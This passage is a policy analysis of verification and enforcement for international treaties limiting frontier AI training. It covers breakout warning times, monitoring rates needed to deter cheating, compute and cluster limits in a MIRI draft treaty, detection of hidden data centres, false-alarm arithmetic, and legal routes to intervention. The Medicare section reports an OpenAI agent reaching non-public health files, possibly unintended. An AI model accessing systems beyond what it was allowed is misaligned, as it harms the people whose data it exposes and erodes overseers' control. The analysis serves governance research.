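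Finke uses these figures to decide how much notice a country should give before it withdraws from an agreement to limit AI. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build. The members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. Finke therefore recommends a notice period of 4 months, which is shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements that an earlier study analysed.

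If a state has to build a data centre first, an intervener has the construction time as well as the training time. If the four-month site held 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state would need almost nine months from the start of building to the end of the 145-day run. That is the longest of the three windows, and a large building site is hard to hide. However, the United States and China already have large data centres. Either could start a forbidden run in one that had served ordinary customers the day before, leaving the intervener only the training time.

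Finke warns that build times could also fall if it becomes easier to build the smallest data centres that the agreement restricts.

### How better algorithms use up time

Training time also depends on how much compute a given capability requires, and that amount falls as researchers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a fixed amount of compute are rapidly becoming more capable. Finke concludes that a treaty capping training compute would therefore slow AI development but not pause it.

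Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every year. The 145-day run would then take 72 days after one year and 36 after two, on the same chips. If the state also doubled its stock of chips every six months, the time would fall by a factor of eight each year, from 145 days to 18 in the first year alone. An inspection schedule that suited the first year of an agreement could therefore be useless in the second, even if every party had obeyed the rules.

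This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict both large training runs and research on algorithms. Research is harder to restrict, because a few people can work on an idea without a large data centre. But an agreement that limits only the size of training runs would, by default, leave governments less time to respond each year.

### Gan's model of a shrinking window

The calculations so far concern a state that needs to reach a fixed level of capability, but governments that fear domination may care more about whether the state overtakes them. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using two countries that have agreed to pause frontier development while they continue safety research. The follower, which is six months behind, secretly resumes work, and the response window lasts until it reaches the level at which the leader stopped.

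The follower makes progress in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from the leader through what Gan calls diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) ÷ *δ*,

where *G* is the gap, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it narrows, because there is less left to copy. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In Gan's full version, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start, and catching up takes 12 months rather than six.

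Gan then assumes that the countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months while their capabilities stay fixed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the speed at which a country could do research doubles every year. A follower that waits before cheating starts from the same capability but with more chips, so it catches up sooner. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same.

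The effect is easy to check by hand for two equal countries, where there is nothing to copy. Suppose that a secret lead becomes decisive once it equals the progress that a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. A country that cheats *d* months into the pause would need

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months

to gain that lead. This is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. Rivals that are close together therefore have less time than a leader and a follower do.

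### Deterring a breakout and catching one

Monitoring has to produce evidence within this window. In Gan's model, findings arrive at random at an average rate of *m* per month, so the chance that none arrives during a window of *w* months is *e*^(−*mw*). If one arrives in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the two race openly.

Gan assigns each outcome a value for the country that is deciding whether to cheat. A pause that both respect is worth 2.5, a secret breakout that nobody answers is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

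3.2 × exp(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − exp(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

This holds when exp(−*mw*) is at most 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68%. With a 12-month window, a rate of only 0.032 findings per month is enough, or about one every 31 months on average.

This surprisingly low rate is enough to deter a calculating government because it would lose much more by getting caught cheating than it stands to gain. But a breakout would still have a 68% chance of going undetected and succeeding if a government tried one anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds or valued dominance more than Gan supposes. An intervening government would therefore need far more monitoring to stop breakouts than to discourage them.

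To hold the chance of success to 10% with a 12-month window, exp(−12*m*) must equal 0.1. That requires

*m* = ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19 findings per month,

or an average wait of 5.2 months. This is six times the rate that deters, and the requirement grows as the window shrinks:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Findings per month needed to limit success to 10% | Average wait at the higher rate (months) |
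|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 0.27 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 2.5 |

Gan also calculates how much monitoring the countries would accept. Each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with an open race, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 for every finding per month. They would therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings per month. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. The window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

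On these numbers, the 10% target cannot be met, even at the start of the pause. If both countries paid for as much monitoring as they would accept, a breakout at that point would still succeed 51% of the time. They would pay for the higher rate only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

Delay in responding makes all this worse because it uses up the time available to intervene. If the other country needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, the last date at which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If slow decisions or preparation delay the restart by two months, that date moves to month 10.9, eight months earlier than with no delay.

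The agreement could hold until month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring were halved, and until month 25.5 if both countries made a verified commitment to do equal safety research. Halving the rate at which the leader's methods leak lengthens the initial window from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate what either step would cost or whether it is feasible. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. No agreement with such a follower could begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

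### How far to trust the model

Gan's argument that growing stocks of chips shorten the warning time during a pause rests on simple reasoning and holds in every variation in the paper. The specific estimates in months deserve much less confidence. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for how much governments would value survival and strategic control, and the calibration is an illustration rather than an estimate of any real country's abilities. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real governments would face false alarms and might not want to reveal secret intelligence.

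The results can change sharply with the assumed danger. The main example assumes fairly mild risks. In Gan's scenario where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart isn't believable until after about six months of safety research. The agreement can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the countries gain so little from pausing that monitoring, at its baseline cost, is worth paying for only during the first few days.

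In Gan's analysis, the leader responds by restarting its own programme and leaves the rival's running. This is the analysis's most important limitation when the aim is to stop a state. Restarting may be quick because a government needs only to give orders at home, whereas halting a rival's programme requires action in another country. An intervening government should therefore expect much longer delays than the one or two months Gan tests, and a shorter window in which to act.

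A restart is also useless against some of the dangers. It may preserve the balance between two governments that fear each other's dominance, but if the rival is about to lose control of its system, a second, rushed project only adds to the risk. The 80% scenario is an example from the leader's side. A government that believed that scenario would have little use for a restart and would have to find a way to make the other side stop.

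The model may understate the time available, because overtaking a paused rival is not in itself a catastrophe. In Gan's calibration, if the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower gets ahead, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. A halt after the follower had overtaken could therefore still prevent harm, unless the follower had already used its temporary lead.

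### Other estimates of leads and takeoff

Gan takes the 12-month starting window from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. The organisation puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms.

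Scher and colleagues estimate about six months, half as long. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months can't settle the disagreement, because it measures how far China trails while the United States keeps advancing. Nobody has seen how fast Chinese developers would advance without newer American models to learn from. An intervening government would be wise to plan for six months, since overestimating the time available would be much worse than underestimating it.

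These estimates describe progress at roughly today's pace. Progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do most AI research, a phase that forecasters call takeoff. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It uses 18 months as a worked example but says it is highly uncertain about the speed. Gan reports that the median forecasts in the organisation's model range from 9 to 18 months. Takeoff could also be much slower, with a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than 3.6 years in the shortest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the longest.

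In Gan's version of an 18-month takeoff, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A government that watched a rival's project for a year might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had plenty of time left. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the rise. If this is roughly right, a government would have much less time to intervene than the length of the takeoff suggests, because it may not get clear evidence of danger until the last few months.

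When takeoff might start is even less certain. The AI Futures Project's staff give median dates for the Automated Coder that range from 2027 to 2030. In late 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the newer model because changing a single parameter, which controls whether progress on longer tasks accelerates, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. No government can build a precise timetable on these forecasts, but the length of Gan's agreement hardly depends on them. Doubling takeoff to 36 months moves the agreement's last workable date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

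### Plan A and the hidden project

The AI Futures Project's main proposal would allow much more time than any of these windows. Its *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a recommended future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, they reach an agreement in 2029, pause when AI matches top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused during an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the parties would destroy chips if the agreement broke down. Gan's model suggests a gentler option. The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so an agreement that also stopped chip stocks from growing would keep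 the window from shrinking.

The plan's defenders think that a secret project would progress slowly because it would have few chips. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to have co-written the plan estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. By the training-time formula, a run that took a leading laboratory 145 days would take the secret project about 12 years.

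Better algorithms would shorten this considerably. If the compute requirement halved every year, the hidden project could wait three years, until the run needed an eighth as much compute, and then finish it in about 18 months. The total of four and a half years is shorter than Plan A's pause. The plan would also make AI research public, which should make cheating easier to notice and reduce the incentive to race, but it would give a hidden project the same new ideas as everyone else.

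The commenter estimates a roughly 10% chance that a hidden project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040. This figure comes from the team's own modelling and assumes that monitoring keeps the project from using the powerful AI systems that the deal allows. The commenter sees a much higher chance, about 50%, that the deal itself would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. A state that broke out after such a collapse would not need to hide and could use all of its chips instead of a small diverted share.

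## Setting the trigger and detecting a breach

To recognise a breakout, a government needs a red line (a stated limit whose crossing should trigger a response) and evidence that a state has crossed it. The available evidence restricts the choice of red line, because if outsiders can't observe whether a state is keeping to a limit, they will either miss a breach or act on a guess.

### Four places to draw the line

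Governments could limit the chips a state keeps outside monitoring, the compute it uses for training, what its models can do, or the harm it does with them.

| Red line | What outsiders can observe | How early | How a state could stay just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored chip clusters | Chip sales, buildings, power use | Often months before training | Spread the chips over many small sites |
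| Training compute | Declarations, and activity in monitored data centres | Before a declared run; perhaps only after a secret one | Get more capability out of the permitted compute |
| Measured capabilities | Test results, if outsiders can use the model | After training, often after release | Keep the model secret or improve it in small steps |
| Harmful use | The damage | Once the attack is under way | Keep each attack small and deniable |

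The earliest signs are the most ambiguous. A building with 10,000 AI chips may only be used to answer customers' questions, whereas disabling a power grid is clearly harmful. A government that fears an uncontrolled superintelligence can't wait for damage, so it has to accept the ambiguity of the first two lines. One that fears only coercion can draw its line at harmful use and rely on defences until then.

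Capabilities come closest to what governments fear, but a foreign government can test only the models it can get hold of, and testing takes time. By June 2026 the US Department of Commerce had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after release, according to Remler, who wants them within 72 hours. Faster testing would help with models that Chinese developers publish, but not with a model that a government kept secret.

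Two states could agree to let each other's experts run tests, but the testers would need to know they had been given the real model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They warn that today's chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced state, and that the science of testing models is still immature.

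Inspectors would have to watch every running copy of a model to catch harmful use before it causes damage. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI system than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. AI companies already screen their users' requests, for example for help with biological weapons, but this screening doesn't cover a state that runs its own model.

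A fifth option is to treat secrecy as the breach. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would not cap AI development but would require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would give both states warning. As Daley notes, though, the leading state would have little reason to sign if it expected its lead to become permanent.

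### The limits in the MIRI draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI combines limits on training with limits on clusters:

- Developers may carry out training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without asking anyone.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who see the training code and data.
- States ban all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
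- States also ban further training of more than 10²³ FLOP on any model that predates the treaty.
- States register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a facility open to inspection.

The drafters would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit compute, which inspectors can measure. They set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with current algorithms. That is slightly below what several near-frontier models used in 2025, which leaves a margin for better algorithms. A run of 10²² FLOP would occupy 16 H100s for about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

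The lower limit for older models exists because developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many had published the weights, so a treaty can only try to stop anyone from improving those models substantially.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is mainly a compromise between safety and practicality. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Even using 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The earlier estimate of five years assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower. A lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are harder to find.

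All these numbers are guesses, as the drafters acknowledge, and other proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that limit training. One would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two others, including one by Miotti and colleagues, would set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the MIRI draft's limit 500-fold but would be legal, with a licence, under the two loosest proposals.

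A state could stay under any of these limits and still make progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run just under the limit in two years would achieve what takes nine times as much compute today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. The draft therefore supplements its restrictions on research with a list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² FLOP, so that using an unfamiliar method would itself be evidence of forbidden research.

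A state could also try to evade the cluster limit by splitting 100,000 H100-equivalents into 6,250 separate groups of 16. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, work on the same task, or have links between machines above 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. It also bans rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring. But enforcing these rules requires finding the groups, and training methods that tolerate slow connections are improving. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats such decentralised training as a serious problem for verification. If developers could train a dangerous model on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks on specialised AI chips would miss it.

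### Finding hidden chips

Supply records are the best starting point because so few companies make the important parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors at those factories could follow each new chip to a monitored building. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training can spread a single training run across many sites.

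Chips that manufacturers have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, although it was never meant to include smaller sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China. China also makes some AI chips itself, and foreign inspectors would have sales records for those only if Beijing supplied them.

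Satellite images and power data can narrow the search, but only for large sites. The table combines figures from Koopmanschap and Barten with the schedule that Scher and colleagues propose for bringing clusters under monitoring. The training times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Appearance from outside | Target date for monitoring |
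|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Very large site with its own power infrastructure | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | Cooling towers or large chillers on an otherwise small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
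| 16 | Under 0.02 megawatts | 2 years | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |

Cooling is the main clue to a data centre in satellite images. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The result is encouraging for large sites, but it comes from one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Power data are also ambiguous. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

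The figures above also assume that no state hides its site. If one did, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically feasible but would be very hard to maintain during a long training run. Old mines and excavated caverns would be easier, with their own power supply and construction disguised as mining.

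A training run that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents 145 days would take a hidden cluster of 10,000 about four years, which gives investigators much longer to find it. But if algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, a run started two years later could reach the same capability on those 10,000 chips in about 160 days. Monitoring that was good enough at the start of an agreement would then miss a dangerous project.

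Governments would do better to make the discovery of a hidden cluster, rather than a training run, the trigger for intervention, since even 10,000 hidden chips could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit before any inspector arrived. The limit includes a safety margin, so that first breach would probably not be dangerous in itself, and governments might still have months before a much larger run finished. But they would have that time only if they acted when they discovered the chips, without waiting for proof of how the chips had been used.

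### What people can reveal

People can reveal sites that are too small for technology to find. Building a data centre involves engineers, electricians and suppliers as well as AI researchers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every size above 16 H100-equivalents, including sizes too small for satellites and power data to help. Their draft offers asylum to informants and their families, and provides for interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so governments could plausibly notice if a few hundred of the best disappeared from public life.

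Whistleblower evidence is less dependable than its rating suggests. Nobody can predict when a whistleblower will come forward, and the states most likely to cheat are also good at frightening people into silence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, some aimed specifically at covert projects. Having many methods helps because a small team working on algorithms leaves much less evidence than a data centre does.

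Inspectors can confirm that a suspected site is a data centre by going inside, where it is easy to recognise. Under the MIRI draft, a state must admit inspectors within 24 hours after the treaty's governing council orders a challenge inspection, and observers can watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. The draft allows 20 such inspections a year in each country, which is far too few to check every building with a large cooling system, so inspectors would need good leads. They could also review the designs of new data centres for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do for reactors.

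### Checking what known chips are doing

After inspectors find a cluster, they still have to establish that nobody is using it for forbidden training. For rented chips, cloud providers already have much of the necessary information. They record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and can estimate total compute from those records without reading the customer's code. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that a customer could divide its work among several providers, so the providers would need to share records, as banks do to detect fraud. These methods don't help when the provider works for the government that is cheating.

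Inspectors need stronger checks when a state is hostile. They could ask the operator for a list of everything the chips have done, then repeat a sample of that work on a computer both sides trust and compare the results. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run, so the records must be nearly complete. If 1% of the chip time is unexplained at a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, that equals 1,000 chips working continuously, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

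Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. In conventional training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, whereas a model answering questions needs to send and receive little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow connection to everything else. Such groups could serve users but couldn't easily join a large training run. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment. The restriction may work less well against post-training, which looks more like ordinary use.

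Inspectors could start some of this work now, using existing methods to count chips, install cameras, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. But in late 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. These include tamper-resistant chips that report their own location and use. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on them and estimated that the work would take two to five more years.

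Researchers are still working on individual components of a detection system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check an operator's claims from the electric current a chip draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later check whether the operator's records were genuine. Others would still have to rerun the computations, judge whether they were legal and search the building for secret transmitters.

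Until such tools are ready, states can use two measures that are technically simple but politically very demanding. Foreign inspectors could stay on site permanently, and where that gave too little assurance, the MIRI draft would require the operator to turn the chips off.

### The observability objection

Without a treaty, governments would have no foreign inspectors and would depend mostly on satellites and spies. MAIM's threats of sabotage would be made under these conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither the United States nor China could watch the other well enough for such threats to be safe. Chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because a new algorithm may matter more. Development is spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret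 it. Spying on a rival's project also looks much like stealing from it, so monitoring could provoke a crisis.

The article's main example is DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed so little infrastructure. The example supports a narrower conclusion than the article draws. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit in the MIRI draft, so a limit that strict would have covered the model if it were well enforced. The officials' mistake was to assume that modest compute meant modest capability. This is a good reason to set compute limits low, and it also suggests that a government could misjudge a rival's capabilities if it estimates them from the rival's stock of chips.

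MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's views rather than the institute's, criticizes the red line. For deterrence to work, a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to monitor the line, and everyone must know where it is. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. According to the essay, this is about as late as anyone could react. A state could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more research each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

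METR's study of Anthropic strengthens this second criticism. If outsiders can't check how much AI speeds up research at a company that let evaluators in, a foreign intelligence agency would have even less evidence.

Hendrycks replies that such a project would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. He may be right about the timing, but from outside, thousands of AI agents doing research would look much like thousands doing customer service, since both are inference on a large cluster. Rivals would need a source inside the project to tell the difference.

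*Superintelligence Strategy* offers another answer: states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state can't monitor until it has the inspections. A government could avoid this by threatening to act against any large site that refused inspection, which would make the refusal the trigger. But it would then be threatening data centres that might not have crossed the red line, and the essay questions whether states would give in to what they would see as blackmail.

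Vague red lines can still deter. The essay mentions Taiwan, where the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would fight. But an invasion fleet is easy to recognise, and a superintelligence project may not be. The essay's solution is to move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This is better for monitoring, but it means giving up some useful AI and would be hard to impose on a rival that hadn't agreed to it.

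### How often an alarm would be right

Even a good detection system produces mostly false alarms when real breaches are rare. Suppose that 5% of the sites analysts examine hide a breach. The system raises an alarm at 80% of the guilty sites and at 10% of the innocent ones. Among 1,000 sites, 50 are guilty and 40 of them set off an alarm. But 95 of the 950 innocent sites do so too. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

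40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

If a government bombed every site with an alarm, seven out of ten of the sites it bombed would have no breach. If only 1% of sites hid a breach, the chance that an alarm was real would drop to about 7%.

A second source with the same accuracy improves matters greatly, provided that its errors are independent of the first's. Both would then raise an alarm at 32 of the guilty sites and at 9.5 of the innocent ones, on average, and

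32 ÷ (32 + 9.5) ≈ 77%.

| Evidence | Chance that the breach is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 30% |
| One alarm, and the second source finds nothing | 9% |
| Two alarms from independent sources | 77% |
| Two alarms, where half of the first source's false alarms also fool the second | 40% |

The independence of sources matters as much as their accuracy. Satellite images and electricity records are a poor pair because a cryptocurrency mine could look like an AI data center in both. An informant's report or a missing shipment of chips is more useful as a second source because any error in it would have a different cause. Governments also have to check that two reports from different agencies don't come from the same informant.

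Requiring two alarms reduces the share of guilty sites the system detects from 80% to 64%. It also adds a delay while the second source is awaited. If that takes a month, a state with a million H100-equivalents can finish the 14.5-day run twice in the meantime.

A sensible government would match its response to the probability of a breach. A 30% chance easily justifies an inspection, which does little damage if the suspicion is wrong. Even a 77% chance is weak grounds for an attack, since nearly one target in four would be innocent.

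The acceptable level of doubt can't be calculated. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements. The negotiators never resolved this and other differences, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

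### Attribution and the Medicare case

Even when an alarm is correct, a government still has to work out who caused the incident and whether they meant to. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

Suppose Australian investigators had found signs of the intrusion in July, with no word from OpenAI. Health records are valuable to criminals and to foreign intelligence services. If the investigators had recognised an American AI system, they could have explained its presence in at least four ways: a criminal was using it, a foreign agency was using it to disguise an operation, the US government had approved the access, or the agent had entered the system without anyone intending it to. The server logs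 would fit all four explanations, so they would barely change what the investigators already believed.

Australia is a close ally of the United States and would have had little reason to suspect an attack. A Chinese ministry that found an American agent in its files might suspect one, as might an American department that found a Chinese agent. An official who shares Remler's view of Chinese companies as potential instruments of the state is likely to mistake a company's accident for a government operation. This mistake is more likely if the agent behaves like a skilled intruder, because skill normally suggests planning.

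The agent's instructions and a record of its actions would be the evidence most likely to establish who was responsible, and the developer would usually hold both. In a crisis between rivals, the quickest way to attribute responsibility correctly may therefore be to get these records from the company under suspicion. Its government would have to release them quickly, and the other side would have to believe them.

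Secret training raises the same problem, because a laboratory might exceed a limit without its government's knowledge, or a foreign customer might do so on rented chips. The MIRI draft largely avoids the question of intent. It makes each state responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits aims at superintelligence. This saves time and removes an easy excuse, but a careless company could cause its country to be treated as if it were attempting a breakout.

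Governments could reduce that danger by requiring companies to report such incidents within a day or two and by agreeing in advance which ones count as serious. Current practice can fall far short of that, as the 84 days in the Medicare case show.

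## Who may order action, and how long authorisation takes

A government that believes another state has crossed a red line must either find legal authority to respond or decide to act without it. No special body of law covers AI projects, but existing law still applies to them. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes a common position that international law applies whatever technology a state uses. The Dutch security think tank HCSS (2025) lists the rules that matter most for military AI: sovereignty, non-intervention, due diligence, the ban on the use of force, and the right of self-defence.

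These rules leave an intervening government four main routes:

| Route | Legal test | Who can block it | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council action | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Any of the five permanent members | 5 days for sanctions on North Korea in 2006; 119 days for force against Iraq in 1990 |
| Self-defence | An armed attack or, on many governments' reading, an imminent one | Nobody in advance | As long as one government takes to decide |
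| Countermeasures | An earlier breach of international law by the target; no use of force | Nobody in advance | As long as one government takes, usually after a demand and an offer of talks |
| Consent by treaty | The target has joined the treaty | Any state that stays out; after that, whoever the voting rules allow | Over two years, so far, for the Council of Europe's AI convention to take effect |

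### The Security Council

The UN Security Council has the widest powers. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions that bind every member state, or authorise force if it considers sanctions inadequate.

The UN Security Council decides what counts as a threat to the peace, which doesn't have to involve an attack. In 2004 it decided that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was such a threat. It could decide the same about an attempt to build superintelligence. Council authorisation is the only route that could clearly make it lawful to use force against a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

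The Council can act quickly when the major powers agree. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after that country's first nuclear test in October 2006. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed sanctions after four days, but it took 119 days to authorise force and then gave Iraq another 47 days to leave. Even if other governments detected the 145-day training run in the earlier example on its first day, a delay of 119 days would leave only 26 days before the run ended.

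A Security Council decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII. China or the United States could therefore veto measures against itself or against a state it protects.

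The General Assembly can hold an emergency session after a veto, but it can only make recommendations. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution the next day. On 2 March, 141 states in the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, but Russia kept fighting.

### Self-defence and the imminence test

A government can invoke self-defence without prior authorisation. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must report it to the Council immediately.

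Many governments think a state may also act against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Force that meets this test is called pre-emptive, while force against a threat that may arise later is called preventive and does not meet it. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike 12 days later.

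AI development fits the imminence test for self-defence poorly. Training a model is not an attack, and the state training it may not be planning one. If its laboratory lost control of the model, the damage could be worse than that of an invasion, but no state would have attacked another.

Imminence is also the wrong test of timing, because it concerns how soon an attack will come, not when an intervener's last chance to prevent the harm will pass. A strike on a data centre during a long training run would be most useful in the early weeks, when no attack is in sight. Once the state has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, an attack may be imminent, but destroying the data centre may no longer help.

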